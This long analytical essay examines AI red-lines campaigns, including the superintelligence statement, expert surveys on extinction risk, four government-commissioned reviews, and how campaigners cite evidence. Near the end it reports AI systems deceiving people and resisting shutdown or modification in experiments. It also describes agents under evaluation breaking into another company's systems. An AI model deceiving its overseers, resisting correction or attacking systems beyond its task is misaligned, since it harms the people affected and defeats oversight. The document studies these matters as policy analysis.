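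The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the strongest of these texts. The institute, a non-profit that had called for a six-month pause in 2023, launched it on 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call. Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) the same day. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public strongly supports going ahead and there is a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

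The organisers' announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell alongside the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. (The web copy is dated March 2026, but the text is from the launch.) Anyone can sign, and the count has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. The signatories therefore form a broad political coalition in which scientists are a small minority.

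The statement's page and Hardin's announcement define the superintelligence to be banned differently. The page says it would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the announcement says it only has to outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A system could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one, and a company accused of breaking the ban would argue that its system met only the looser one.

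Russell, who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is partly right, because a ban that ends once its conditions are met isn't a red line in the Global Call's sense. But the statement calls for a prohibition, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same announcement that "experts want to ban it".

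The institute says it wants to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a list of names can do that. Tegmark's remark is a broader claim about experts in general, most of whom have not signed.

### What researchers say when somebody asks them

The longest-running survey of the field comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, and covers researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports the main figures, and *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the essayist Hanania, gives the spread of answers.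 Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, recalculated the spread for the previous round from the original data. Both rounds asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 2,778 | 1,580 |
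| Share of those contacted | 15% | About 10% |
| Answers to this question | 1,321 | 1,489 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 18% |
| Spread | Middle 90% of answers: 0% to 70% | Middle half of answers: 1% to 25% |

The median doubled, but this may be weak evidence that researchers changed their minds. The 2023 survey used several versions of the question, one of which already had a median of 10%, and a smaller share of researchers replied in 2024. The answers also predate what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026.

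Readers can easily mistake a median for a shared view. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, said on a public affairs programme described in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view among surveyed researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He quoted the number correctly, but the question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive, and at least a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less.

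About three quarters of the respondents put the risk at 1% or more, which would be intolerable in aviation, so Hanania goes too far when he concludes from the same numbers that "the field can't agree on anything". One of his readers objected that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy. Another suggested that some of the optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to step in, in which case those estimates are no argument against stepping in. Both objections seem right, and they support the 2023 sentence about a global priority quite well. They don't show that a ban is the right response, because people who agree that a risk is too high can still disagree about what would reduce it.

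By contrast, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and that the answers suggest most are not concerned. The two surveys' results may be compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about other things. Experts also agree more readily about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters with strong track records gave 70%.

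Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans, since they are probably repeating published surveys. When he put the 2023 question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%.

The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. He considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown, and TVW quoted him as saying that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger. He has also called today's language models a technological dead end, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. One eminent dissenter doesn't refute a consensus, but many survey respondents also give low estimates of the risk.

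### Who signs, and who answers

Critics rightly say that the people who sign such statements are self-selected, and self-selection can make a very large difference. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject put the risk at a median of about 50% before it began, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The questions were worded slightly differently and asked two years apart, but the gap is tenfold.

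Choosing experts more carefully doesn't entirely remove selection bias. Of the 272 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), almost 99% had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They are well informed, but people who think a risk is negligible seldom make a career of studying it. About four fifths of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe, and two came from Africa.

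Surveys face a similar charge. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints about AI Impacts' ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and about questions that promote the idea of extinction by asking about it. Grace answered the charge of self-selection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team wrote to around 20,000 researchers individually in 2023, paid those who took part, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Most tellingly, the median estimate was 5% both for researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines and for everyone else.

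That reply refutes the idea that committed activists produced the result. It can't show what the 85% who didn't respond think, and it concerns the 2023 round, not the later one, which had fewer responses. About 40% of respondents had put at least a 10% probability on extinction or something as bad. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond. The true share would then be about 18%, well short of a consensus but much more than a fringe.

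Grace thinks the forecasts matter because people used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey shows that some are. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. The UCL survey is at least as vulnerable to self-selection, since only 4% of the researchers it contacted replied, according to Grace.

### Who would declare the consensus?

Under the superintelligence statement, disagreement among experts keeps the prohibition in place, whereas in most arguments about regulation it helps the opponents. LeCun's dissent, for example, would not help to lift the prohibition unless most of his colleagues came to share his confidence.

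The signatories don't say who would decide that scientists agree. The UN panel is an obvious candidate, since it already records where scientists agree. But if a treaty lifted a ban once the panel found agreement, the members would in effect be making policy, and governments would fight over who sits on the panel. The panel also isn't allowed to examine military AI, where a state might well first try to build superintelligence. The Safety Report's team has no explicit limit of this kind, but Bengio chairs that report, co-chairs the panel and signed the statement, so developers would object to him as a judge. A survey would avoid that problem but would have the low response rates.

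The wording makes the test even harder to meet, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, not merely that it can be. Computer scientists can judge whether a method of control works, but they have no special authority on whether every company and government will use it. The wording also leaves "broad" undefined. If it meant that nine in ten researchers put the risk of extinction below 1%, the 2024 survey suggests that the field is far from that level of agreement, although that survey covered AI in general and not a particular safe design.

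Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, so scientists would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems to agree that one could be built safely. The prohibition would allow both, and Bengio hopes that researchers can work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". If they succeed, agreement might come fairly quickly. Otherwise the prohibition has no end date, and Russell's claim that it isn't a ban becomes hard to defend. Medicines regulators also put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but they specify the trials they want and make the decision themselves, without waiting for pharmacologists in general to agree. Campaigners could propose the same arrangement for AI and keep most of what the signatories want.

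The signatories also require a consensus to lift the prohibition but not to impose it, and there is no sign of a consensus for imposing it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and a quarter preferred the current pace. Only 15.7% wanted even a temporary halt. The sample is small, and a halt to all the most powerful models is a broader measure than a ban on superintelligence. Some of those who would merely slow development might support the narrower ban, but Cybernews does not seem to have asked them about it.

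## What have government-commissioned reviews said about prohibition?

Unlike the two international AI assessments, commissioned reviews are allowed to recommend bans. Two of the four reviews compared here did so, and one of the proposed bans became law five years later.

| | EU expert group, 2018–2019 | Gladstone AI, 2024 | California working group, 2025 | Chemical weapons working group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
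| Who ordered it? | European Commission | US State Department | Governor of California | Head of the chemical weapons organisation |
| What was it asked for? | Ethics guidelines, then policy recommendations | An action plan | Principles for state policy | Short- and long-term actions |
| What did it say about prohibition? | Nothing firm in the guidelines, then a ban on mass scoring of people | A legal ceiling on the computing power used to train AI | No ban | No ban |
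| What followed? | The AI Act banned eight practices | No ceiling became law | A transparency law, SB 53 | Member states discussed it |

### How the EU group lost its red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. It asked the group first for voluntary ethics guidelines and then for recommendations on policy and investment. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting the guidelines' red lines.

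Metzinger gave his account of the drafting in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an April 2019 article. The draft red lines covered lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed. Many industry representatives, along with members who wanted a more positive document, then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. The published guidelines have a section on "critical concerns" instead.

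This is one disappointed participant's account, but other evidence supports parts of it. In slides for the European Parliament three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) reported that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" and that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, which draws on interviews with several members of the group, also blames industry in its headline. The mathematician Olle Häggström shared the disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), but he isn't a neutral witness, because he had helped Metzinger with passages that the group didn't use. The best evidence may be the group's own public draft of December 2018, in which the members wrote that they had not agreed on how much concern the listed uses deserved. The dispute therefore existed months before the final text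 came out.

The members who objected had a reasonable case too. A voluntary code can't forbid anything, and arguably only elected legislators should impose bans. The guidelines also had a commercial purpose. Metzinger told the magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that ethically trustworthy technology was supposed to be Europe's selling point against the United States and China. A list of forbidden products would have been an odd fit for that purpose. However, his slides list red lines among the things the guidelines were meant to cover.

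In an article extract that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise he is "not proud" of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders that corporations were cultivating ethical debates to delay regulation.

Regulation came anyway, partly through the same group. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the members published their *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. They told governments to ban the mass-scale scoring of individuals with AI and to take a precautionary approach to applications with "unacceptable" risks. Industry members had therefore not opposed every prohibition. They may have found it easier to accept a ban addressed to governments than a list addressed to themselves, especially since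 few European companies were selling systems for scoring citizens.

The Commission did not take up the idea at once. When it published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained that it had failed to listen to its own experts, in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. In January 2021 some 60 civil society organisations, led by European Digital Rights, publicly asked for red lines in the coming bill. That April the Commission proposed banning four practices, and negotiations raised the number to eight in the AI Act of 2024. Article 5 forbids social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of facial images, for example. It also forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places, but allows exceptions, so not every ban is a strict red line.

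Of the three items in Metzinger's account, Article 5 bans only social scoring. The Act exempts military systems, including autonomous weapons. It also doesn't forbid uncontrollable AI, although it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. Banning social scoring didn't depend on forecasts of AI capabilities, as banning uncontrollable systems would.

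The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite the EU AI Act's "unacceptable risk" tier as proof that red lines already exist. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, has signed the call. The precedent is good evidence that governments can ban uses of AI, but weaker evidence that they will ban AI capabilities.

### The Gladstone report's hard limits

In late 2022, the US State Department commissioned a much bolder review, *Defense in Depth* (2024), from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that ran AI briefings for officials. The company received about $250,000 and spoke to more than 200 people, including government employees and staff of leading AI companies. *Defense in Depth* raised concerns about the use of AI as a weapon and about loss of control, and warned that in the worst case advanced AI could threaten human extinction.

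Billy Perrigo of *TIME*, who broke the story in March 2024, described the report's main recommendations. Congress would make it illegal to train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, possibly just above what the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini had used. Companies would also need permission to train and deploy models above a lower threshold. The report also urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, with possible prison sentences for offenders.

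A ceiling on computing power differs from the red lines in the Global Call because it forbids a system for its size, regardless of what the system does. Officials can measure computing power more easily than a system's deception or tendency to copy itself, so the ceiling is easier to enforce. But size is only a proxy for danger, and a ceiling near GPT-4's level would have banned the largest models that companies later built, including any that proved harmless. Better training methods would also have let models below the ceiling become dangerous.

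The report also carried a disclaimer that its contents did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, and a spokesperson repeated this to CNN. Campaigners who call it "a US government report" are claiming too much, because it gives the opinion of a small company that the government paid to write it.

The evidence behind that opinion was hard to check, since many of the interviewees were anonymous. CNN reported that technical staff at leading AI companies privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, which doesn't refute a 4% estimate but shows why readers would want to know who gave the figures and how Gladstone chose those people. Interviews can reveal that people inside companies are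 worried, but they are a weak basis for deciding where a criminal prohibition should begin.

The report got a good deal of press coverage but had little visible effect on law. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told *TIME* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ceiling. At the time, the government required developers to report their largest training runs, under an order President Biden had issued in October 2023, before the report came out. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

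### California chooses transparency

California's review followed a dispute over a bill that came close to a prohibition. In 2024 the legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. Among other requirements, it would have barred developers from releasing a large AI model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and announced that he would seek advice from leading academics.

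Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Bommasani, who wanted NeurIPS to help AI researchers form a consensus, was one of the group's two lead writers.

Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, takes no position on any particular bill and proposes no ban. It recommends that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check those disclosures, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of harmful incidents. The report summarizes this approach as "trust but verify". It argues for getting information out of AI companies early, citing tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which knew their products were harmful long before the public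 did.

The working group warned of severe and possibly irreversible harms, and said that evidence on biological weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft. It also argued that policymakers need not wait for observed harm before acting. A campaigner could accept all of this and still ask for a prohibition, but the group concluded that the state should first find out more.

Wiener already had another bill, SB 53, before the legislature. He added the report's main ideas on transparency to it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, fifteen weeks after the report came out. The biggest developers must now publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law is weaker on verification, since companies must disclose how they use outside evaluators but don't have to submit to an audit.

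SB 53 requires the biggest developers to describe the thresholds at which they consider a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic, but it doesn't ban any AI system. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own plan, so a written promise to stop development at some point becomes enforceable. However, the company can rewrite the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law is useful to campaigners, but it falls far short of a limit that the company can't change. Wiener has since signed the Global Call.

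### The chemical weapons report

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees a treaty that already works like a red line, since it bans chemical weapons outright. Its Director-General set up a working group on AI for all of 2025, with 15 members from 14 countries. The EU and the United States helped fund it, and China hosted one of its three main meetings.

The group's report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reproduces its terms of reference. The Director-General asked which existing safeguards could help prevent misuse of AI and wanted a list of recommended actions. The terms did not rule out a prohibition, but none of the 16 recommendations is one. Eight are about the OPCW using AI itself, for example to process countries' declarations or train inspectors. The rest deal with monitoring, outreach and help for member states. Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026)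 call the analysis "policy-neutral" in their slide presentation, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, and leave political considerations to the Director-General and the member states. That is a slightly odd description of a report that makes recommendations, but it probably explains why the report doesn't recommend a prohibition.

The Global Call's organisers say that the list of misuse risks begun by the working group "can form the basis of emerging red lines". This is loosely right, since the working group describes such risks. It cites an experiment in which an AI system generated tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. It also points out that someone could use AI design tools and a remotely operated laboratory to make a complex molecule without touching the ingredients.

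But the group recommends a list of *indicators*, or signs that somebody may be misusing AI, such as unusual patterns of queries on chemistry platforms and the purchase of toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". These signs can help the authorities decide whom to investigate. Many will have innocent explanations, so they can't serve as prohibitions without a lot more work.

Campaigners may find more to use in the OPCW working group's discussion of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis. The group suggests that these vendors could check users' identities, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and run "red-flag" tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. A treaty could in principle forbid the release of any model that failed such a test. The group presents the vendor measures as possibilities, which it adapted from research on biological tools,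 and does not say what result would count as a failure.

A prohibition would be hard to draft, as one recommendation shows. The group wants the OPCW to explore using AI to find new routes to known chemical weapons, particularly routes that avoid controlled ingredients, so that it can spot gaps in its inspections. One of the Global Call's sample red lines would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". Read literally, that could cover the OPCW's own defensive tool. A workable rule would need to exempt defensive research or test the user's purpose, but the phrase "under any circumstances" leaves little room for either.

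The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General replied that any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if somebody uses it to kill or harm through its toxic properties, whatever its origin or method of production. The treaty would therefore already cover a poison designed by an AI system, and a new red line would add only a ban on certain tools for designing it.

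The report's official status was also unsettled when it appeared. On 10 March 2026 the Director-General told the OPCW's Executive Council that his Scientific Advisory Board still needed to formally adopt the report, after which he would need to endorse it. The next day, the OPCW issued a press release about its "landmark report", according to the catalogue in CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*.

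Eighteen delegations spoke about emerging technologies at that meeting, and OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records no decision on AI under that item. In *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) welcomed the report and stressed continuous monitoring. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, Korczynski (2026) called the recommendations "well-balanced" on behalf of Germany and asked for concrete steps. India (2026) only took note of the recommendations and wanted member states to discuss costs and human oversight first. None of these three statements mentions a prohibition.

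Campaigners had begun to cite the working group before it reported. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a campaign group that has signed the Global Call, listed the working group's creation among signs that institutions were taking AI and chemical weapons more seriously. That was fair, but the finished report is harder to present as a step towards a ban, because neither the experts nor the three governments quoted above described it that way.

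### Do bolder reviews achieve less?

Gladstone AI's report, commissioned by the US State Department, recommended hard limits on AI development, but the government did not endorse them. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended transparency requirements, and the state enacted a law on transparency within months.

However, the disclaimer on the Gladstone report is poor evidence for this. The EU group's ethics guidelines contain no red lines, yet they carry a similar notice that they do not represent the Commission's official position. Governments routinely put such notices on work by outsiders before anybody has reacted to the contents. The notices make a report easier to disown later, whether it is mild or bold.

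California's success also had causes other than moderation. Newsom had just vetoed a stricter bill and chose one of that bill's opponents to help lead the review, so he was likely to get advice he could sign into law. Wiener also had a bill ready to incorporate that advice. Gladstone had neither advantage, because the State Department doesn't write domestic AI law and no comparable bill was waiting in Congress. If governments tend to order moderate reviews when they want moderate laws, moderate reviews and moderate laws will occur together even if the reviews change nobody's mind.

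The OPCW report is also moderate, and it has not changed the treaty, though a few months is too soon to expect that. The EU group fits the pattern least well, because it proposed a ban and the EU eventually enacted one. However, the group's influence is hard to separate from that of the civil society groups and members of the European Parliament who pressed for more.

How successful a review seems also depends on the campaigner's goal and on when the review is judged. Campaigners who want any AI law at all have reason to admire the California report, but those who want prohibitions have more to learn from the EU, where a slow and frustrating process produced several. In early 2020, the EU group's red lines seemed to have failed, and even its own members said that the Commission was ignoring them.

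Four cases can't settle any of this, because the reviews differ in subject, legal setting, their sponsors' powers and how much they recommended, and any of these differences could explain the results. All four reviews are also well known, and a fair comparison would have to include those that governments forgot. The cases do show that there is no strict rule in either direction, since one group recommended a ban that became law, and California passed a law on the advice of a group that recommended no ban.

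## How do red lines campaigns cite and frame expert findings?

The Global Call, probably the most prominent campaign for international red lines, makes little use of the two international AI assessments. Its organisers rely mostly on individual studies, company documents and signatures. Their FAQ mentions the 2026 Safety Report once, to show that experts take red lines seriously rather than to show that AI is dangerous.

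The examples below come from the Global Call's website, a blog post promoting it, and some news stories, summaries and expert papers. Readers can compare the claim in each example with its source, but the examples are not a representative sample. None of them shows PauseAI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute citing either assessment. PauseAI and the president of the Future of Life Institute have signed the Global Call, but groups that share a demand may argue for it differently.

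### What the Global Call asks for

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society lead the campaign. It began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 individual signatories and 50 organisations, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by supporters on the OECD's AI policy website. By July 2026 the campaign's site listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

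The signatories want governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' next steps are more modest. By the same date, they hope that either the General Assembly will pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or willing countries will issue a joint statement launching talks on a treaty. Governments could do either without prohibiting anything. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to develop a framework within a year, so he doesn't seem to have expected one by December.

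The statement is short and cites no documents. Most of its wording is careful. The signatories write that AI "could soon" far surpass human capabilities and increase the risk of engineered pandemics, disinformation and mass unemployment, and that "many experts" warn it will become harder to control in the coming years. "Many" is correct, and the signatories don't claim "most", but they don't mention that other experts disagree. Their least qualified claim is that some present systems have "already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior".

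### The evidence on the campaign's website

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* give most of their evidence in their answers to common questions, which they have updated since the launch.

| Claim | Support given | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse is an emerging risk | Williams et al., 2025 | One study |
| AI systems deceive people and resist control | Greenblatt et al., 2024 | One study |
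| The newest models pose a medium to high biological risk | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Companies' ratings of their own models |
| AI may soon be able to copy itself and spread online | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Expert forecast |
| Scientists want specific red lines | Beijing statement, 2024; Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 | Consensus statements |
| AI companies accept the need for red lines | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary promises |
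| Red lines are an "emerging governance concept" | Safety Report, 2026 | International assessment |
| Red lines are the measure with the widest support among research institutes and think tanks | No source named | None |

The company ratings need careful interpretation because OpenAI treated its 2025 models as "High" only as a precaution. Anthropic's levels, as Bengio and colleagues list them, start at ASL-1 and don't include one called "medium", so that word is presumably the organisers' own translation. By July 2026, the rated models were no longer the companies' newest.

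The forecast also dates from 2024. Its experts thought that AI systems might be able to replicate and spread on their own as early as late 2025, with a median date of 2027. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, found that systems still couldn't reliably complete key steps of copying themselves. The median could still turn out to be right, but the organisers kept the forecast on the page when a newer, better-reviewed and less alarming finding was available.

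The Beijing statement supports the organisers' claim much better. Its signatories asked for the red line on self-copying that the organisers attribute to them, and in one place the organisers even soften it, from a prohibition to "restricting" self-copying systems. The organisers call the line a consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists, which is fair if the reader understands that the meeting was small.

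The organisers also quote OpenAI's policy for models with critical cyber capabilities, which is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The quotation matches the table of company safety policies that Bengio and colleagues compiled. But the policy lets OpenAI resume once the safeguards are good enough, whereas a red line in the organisers' sense allows no exceptions. Citing Meta or the South Korean company Naver would have made their case stronger. According to the same table, Meta would not release a model at its "high" risk level and would stop developing one at its "critical" level, and Naver would not deploy a high-risk system. These policies are still self-imposed, and Bengio and colleagues note that outside checks on compliance are limited and that companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

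When they claim wide support, the organisers may have in mind the public consultation before the 2025 AI Action Summit and the civil society poll that the OECD post mentions. Those would show support among people who chose to take part. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which AI researchers were divided on whether red lines for autonomous AI research would be effective, and even the supporters saw difficulties. One thought that a red line becomes less relevant to the danger as it becomes more concrete. Another feared that drawing lines too early could hold back useful work. A former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The interviews covered one kind of red line, and the organisers were talking about institutions rather than individual researchers,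 so both could be right, but the phrase "widely supported" leaves out these doubts.

### Borrowing authority

The campaign's simplest use of experts is to count them. Its site opens with "15 Nobel Prize and Turing Award recipients", and the list of signatories does include fifteen people described in roughly those terms. Three of them are included because of a Nobel Peace Prize awarded to an organisation. Ahmet Üzümcü accepted the prize on behalf of the chemical weapons watchdog, and Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini held posts at the IPCC, which shared the prize as a body. Only four of the fifteen have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

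The other signatories also have relevant expertise. An economist can judge a claim about mass unemployment, Jennifer Doudna knows a good deal about what biologists can build, and Üzümcü has run an international inspection regime. Their signatures are good evidence that serious people want a treaty, but weaker evidence on whether people will lose control of AI, the claim for which a reader most needs an expert.

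Counts of countries are easier to get wrong. The Safety Report refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". In a summary on Bengio's website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give the exact figure as 29 countries plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. Shortening this to "backed by 30 countries" gets the number slightly wrong and, more seriously, misstates the countries' role, because they nominated advisers and did not endorse the findings.

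Campaigners also cite institutions for demands that the institutions never made. The Global Call's organisers write that major AI companies acknowledged the need for red lines at the 2024 Seoul summit. Further down the same page, they quote the companies' actual promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", which makes the thresholds conditional. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from an expert workshop, describes the resulting company policies as thresholds that trigger mitigation, such as tighter security or a pause in deployment. The organisers give readers enough information to notice the difference, but someone who stops at the first claim will think that the companies agreed to more than they did.

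Experts can make the same mistake with campaigners' material. In a footnote on red lines initiatives, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) credits the supporters' blog post to the "OECD AI Policy Observatory". The post is on the OECD's website, and web pages are often cited this way, but it ends with a notice that its arguments do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its members. A reader who sees only the footnote could easily conclude that an intergovernmental organisation had called for global red lines.

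Other campaigners rely on different kinds of expert document. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute based his claim that "experts want to ban" superintelligence on a list of signatures, and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the median of a survey. Two remarks are limited evidence, but they suggest that campaigners who want the strictest bans do not need the international assessments. That would make sense, because signatories and survey respondents can express alarm that an assessment's writers would have to qualify.

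### Dropping the hedge, or using it

When the campaign began, most of the evidence that AI systems deceive people came from experiments designed to test for deception. The signatories did not mention this when they wrote that systems had "already exhibited" such behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* also omits this context when it states that models have "even resisted shutdown or modification". Both statements are true, but many readers would assume they describe ordinary use.

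The omission became less misleading in summer 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to the UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Although the agents were being tested, they attacked a real company. Campaigners who mention this incident don't need to blur the line between experiments and the world, but those who cite the older studies should still say where the behaviour occurred.

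A second approach is to present a cautious finding as a minimum. Ressa, who has signed the Global Call, gave the best example when she called the UN panel's report "the floor of our concern", but she was speaking as the panel's co-chair. The campaign's organisers use similar language about policy rather than evidence when they describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". That is a claim about diplomacy, which no assessment of AI can support.

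Campaigners can also present uncertainty as a reason to act. This is the most honest approach, because they don't have to hide anything. The Global Call says governments must act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that the UN panel's press release gave a similar warning about waiting for clear evidence.

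The supporters go much further in their post. They want developers to prove in advance that a system will not cross a red line, as nuclear operators must show that a serious failure is extremely improbable. They ask whether developers of today's language models could do so, and answer "probably they cannot". Nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a given output, and users keep finding prompts that get around its safeguards. The supporters even think a good analysis would probably show that the models *will* cross the lines, in which case developers would have to redesign their systems from the start.

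This position is consistent and treats scientists' ignorance as a reason for caution. But it implies that a strictly enforced red line on, for example, helping with biological weapons could keep most current language models off the market. That is hard to reconcile with the organisers' assurance that red lines would allow "safe innovation to continue", unless they think very little of the current industry is safe. It also makes the minimum that governments are asked to agree on look rather demanding, since they might accept a ban on a few extreme systems but resist a burden of proof that ordinary chatbots would not meet.

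Officials also switch between the two approaches. In the press release for the UN panel's report, Guterres said that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand", which treats ignorance as the problem. At the launch, according to UN News (2026), he said that "the science is here" and that "we can no longer say we did not know". The second version is more rousing, but the panel had listed many unknowns, including how much AI increases the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

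### Campaigners as producers of evidence

The organisers have begun to gather expert opinion themselves. They report six workshops in five countries within six months, with diplomats, company researchers and civil society leaders among the participants. They write that the same six areas "surfaced independently" at every workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

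"Independently" is probably too strong. The organisers convened the workshops and set their topic. The six areas also closely match the examples of red lines on the organisers' website, although some of those examples may have been added afterwards. A diplomat who attends a workshop on AI red lines has very likely read the campaign's list. Governments can still use the agreement to decide where to start negotiating, but it is much weaker evidence that these are the six worst dangers, or that experts without an interest in red lines would have chosen them.

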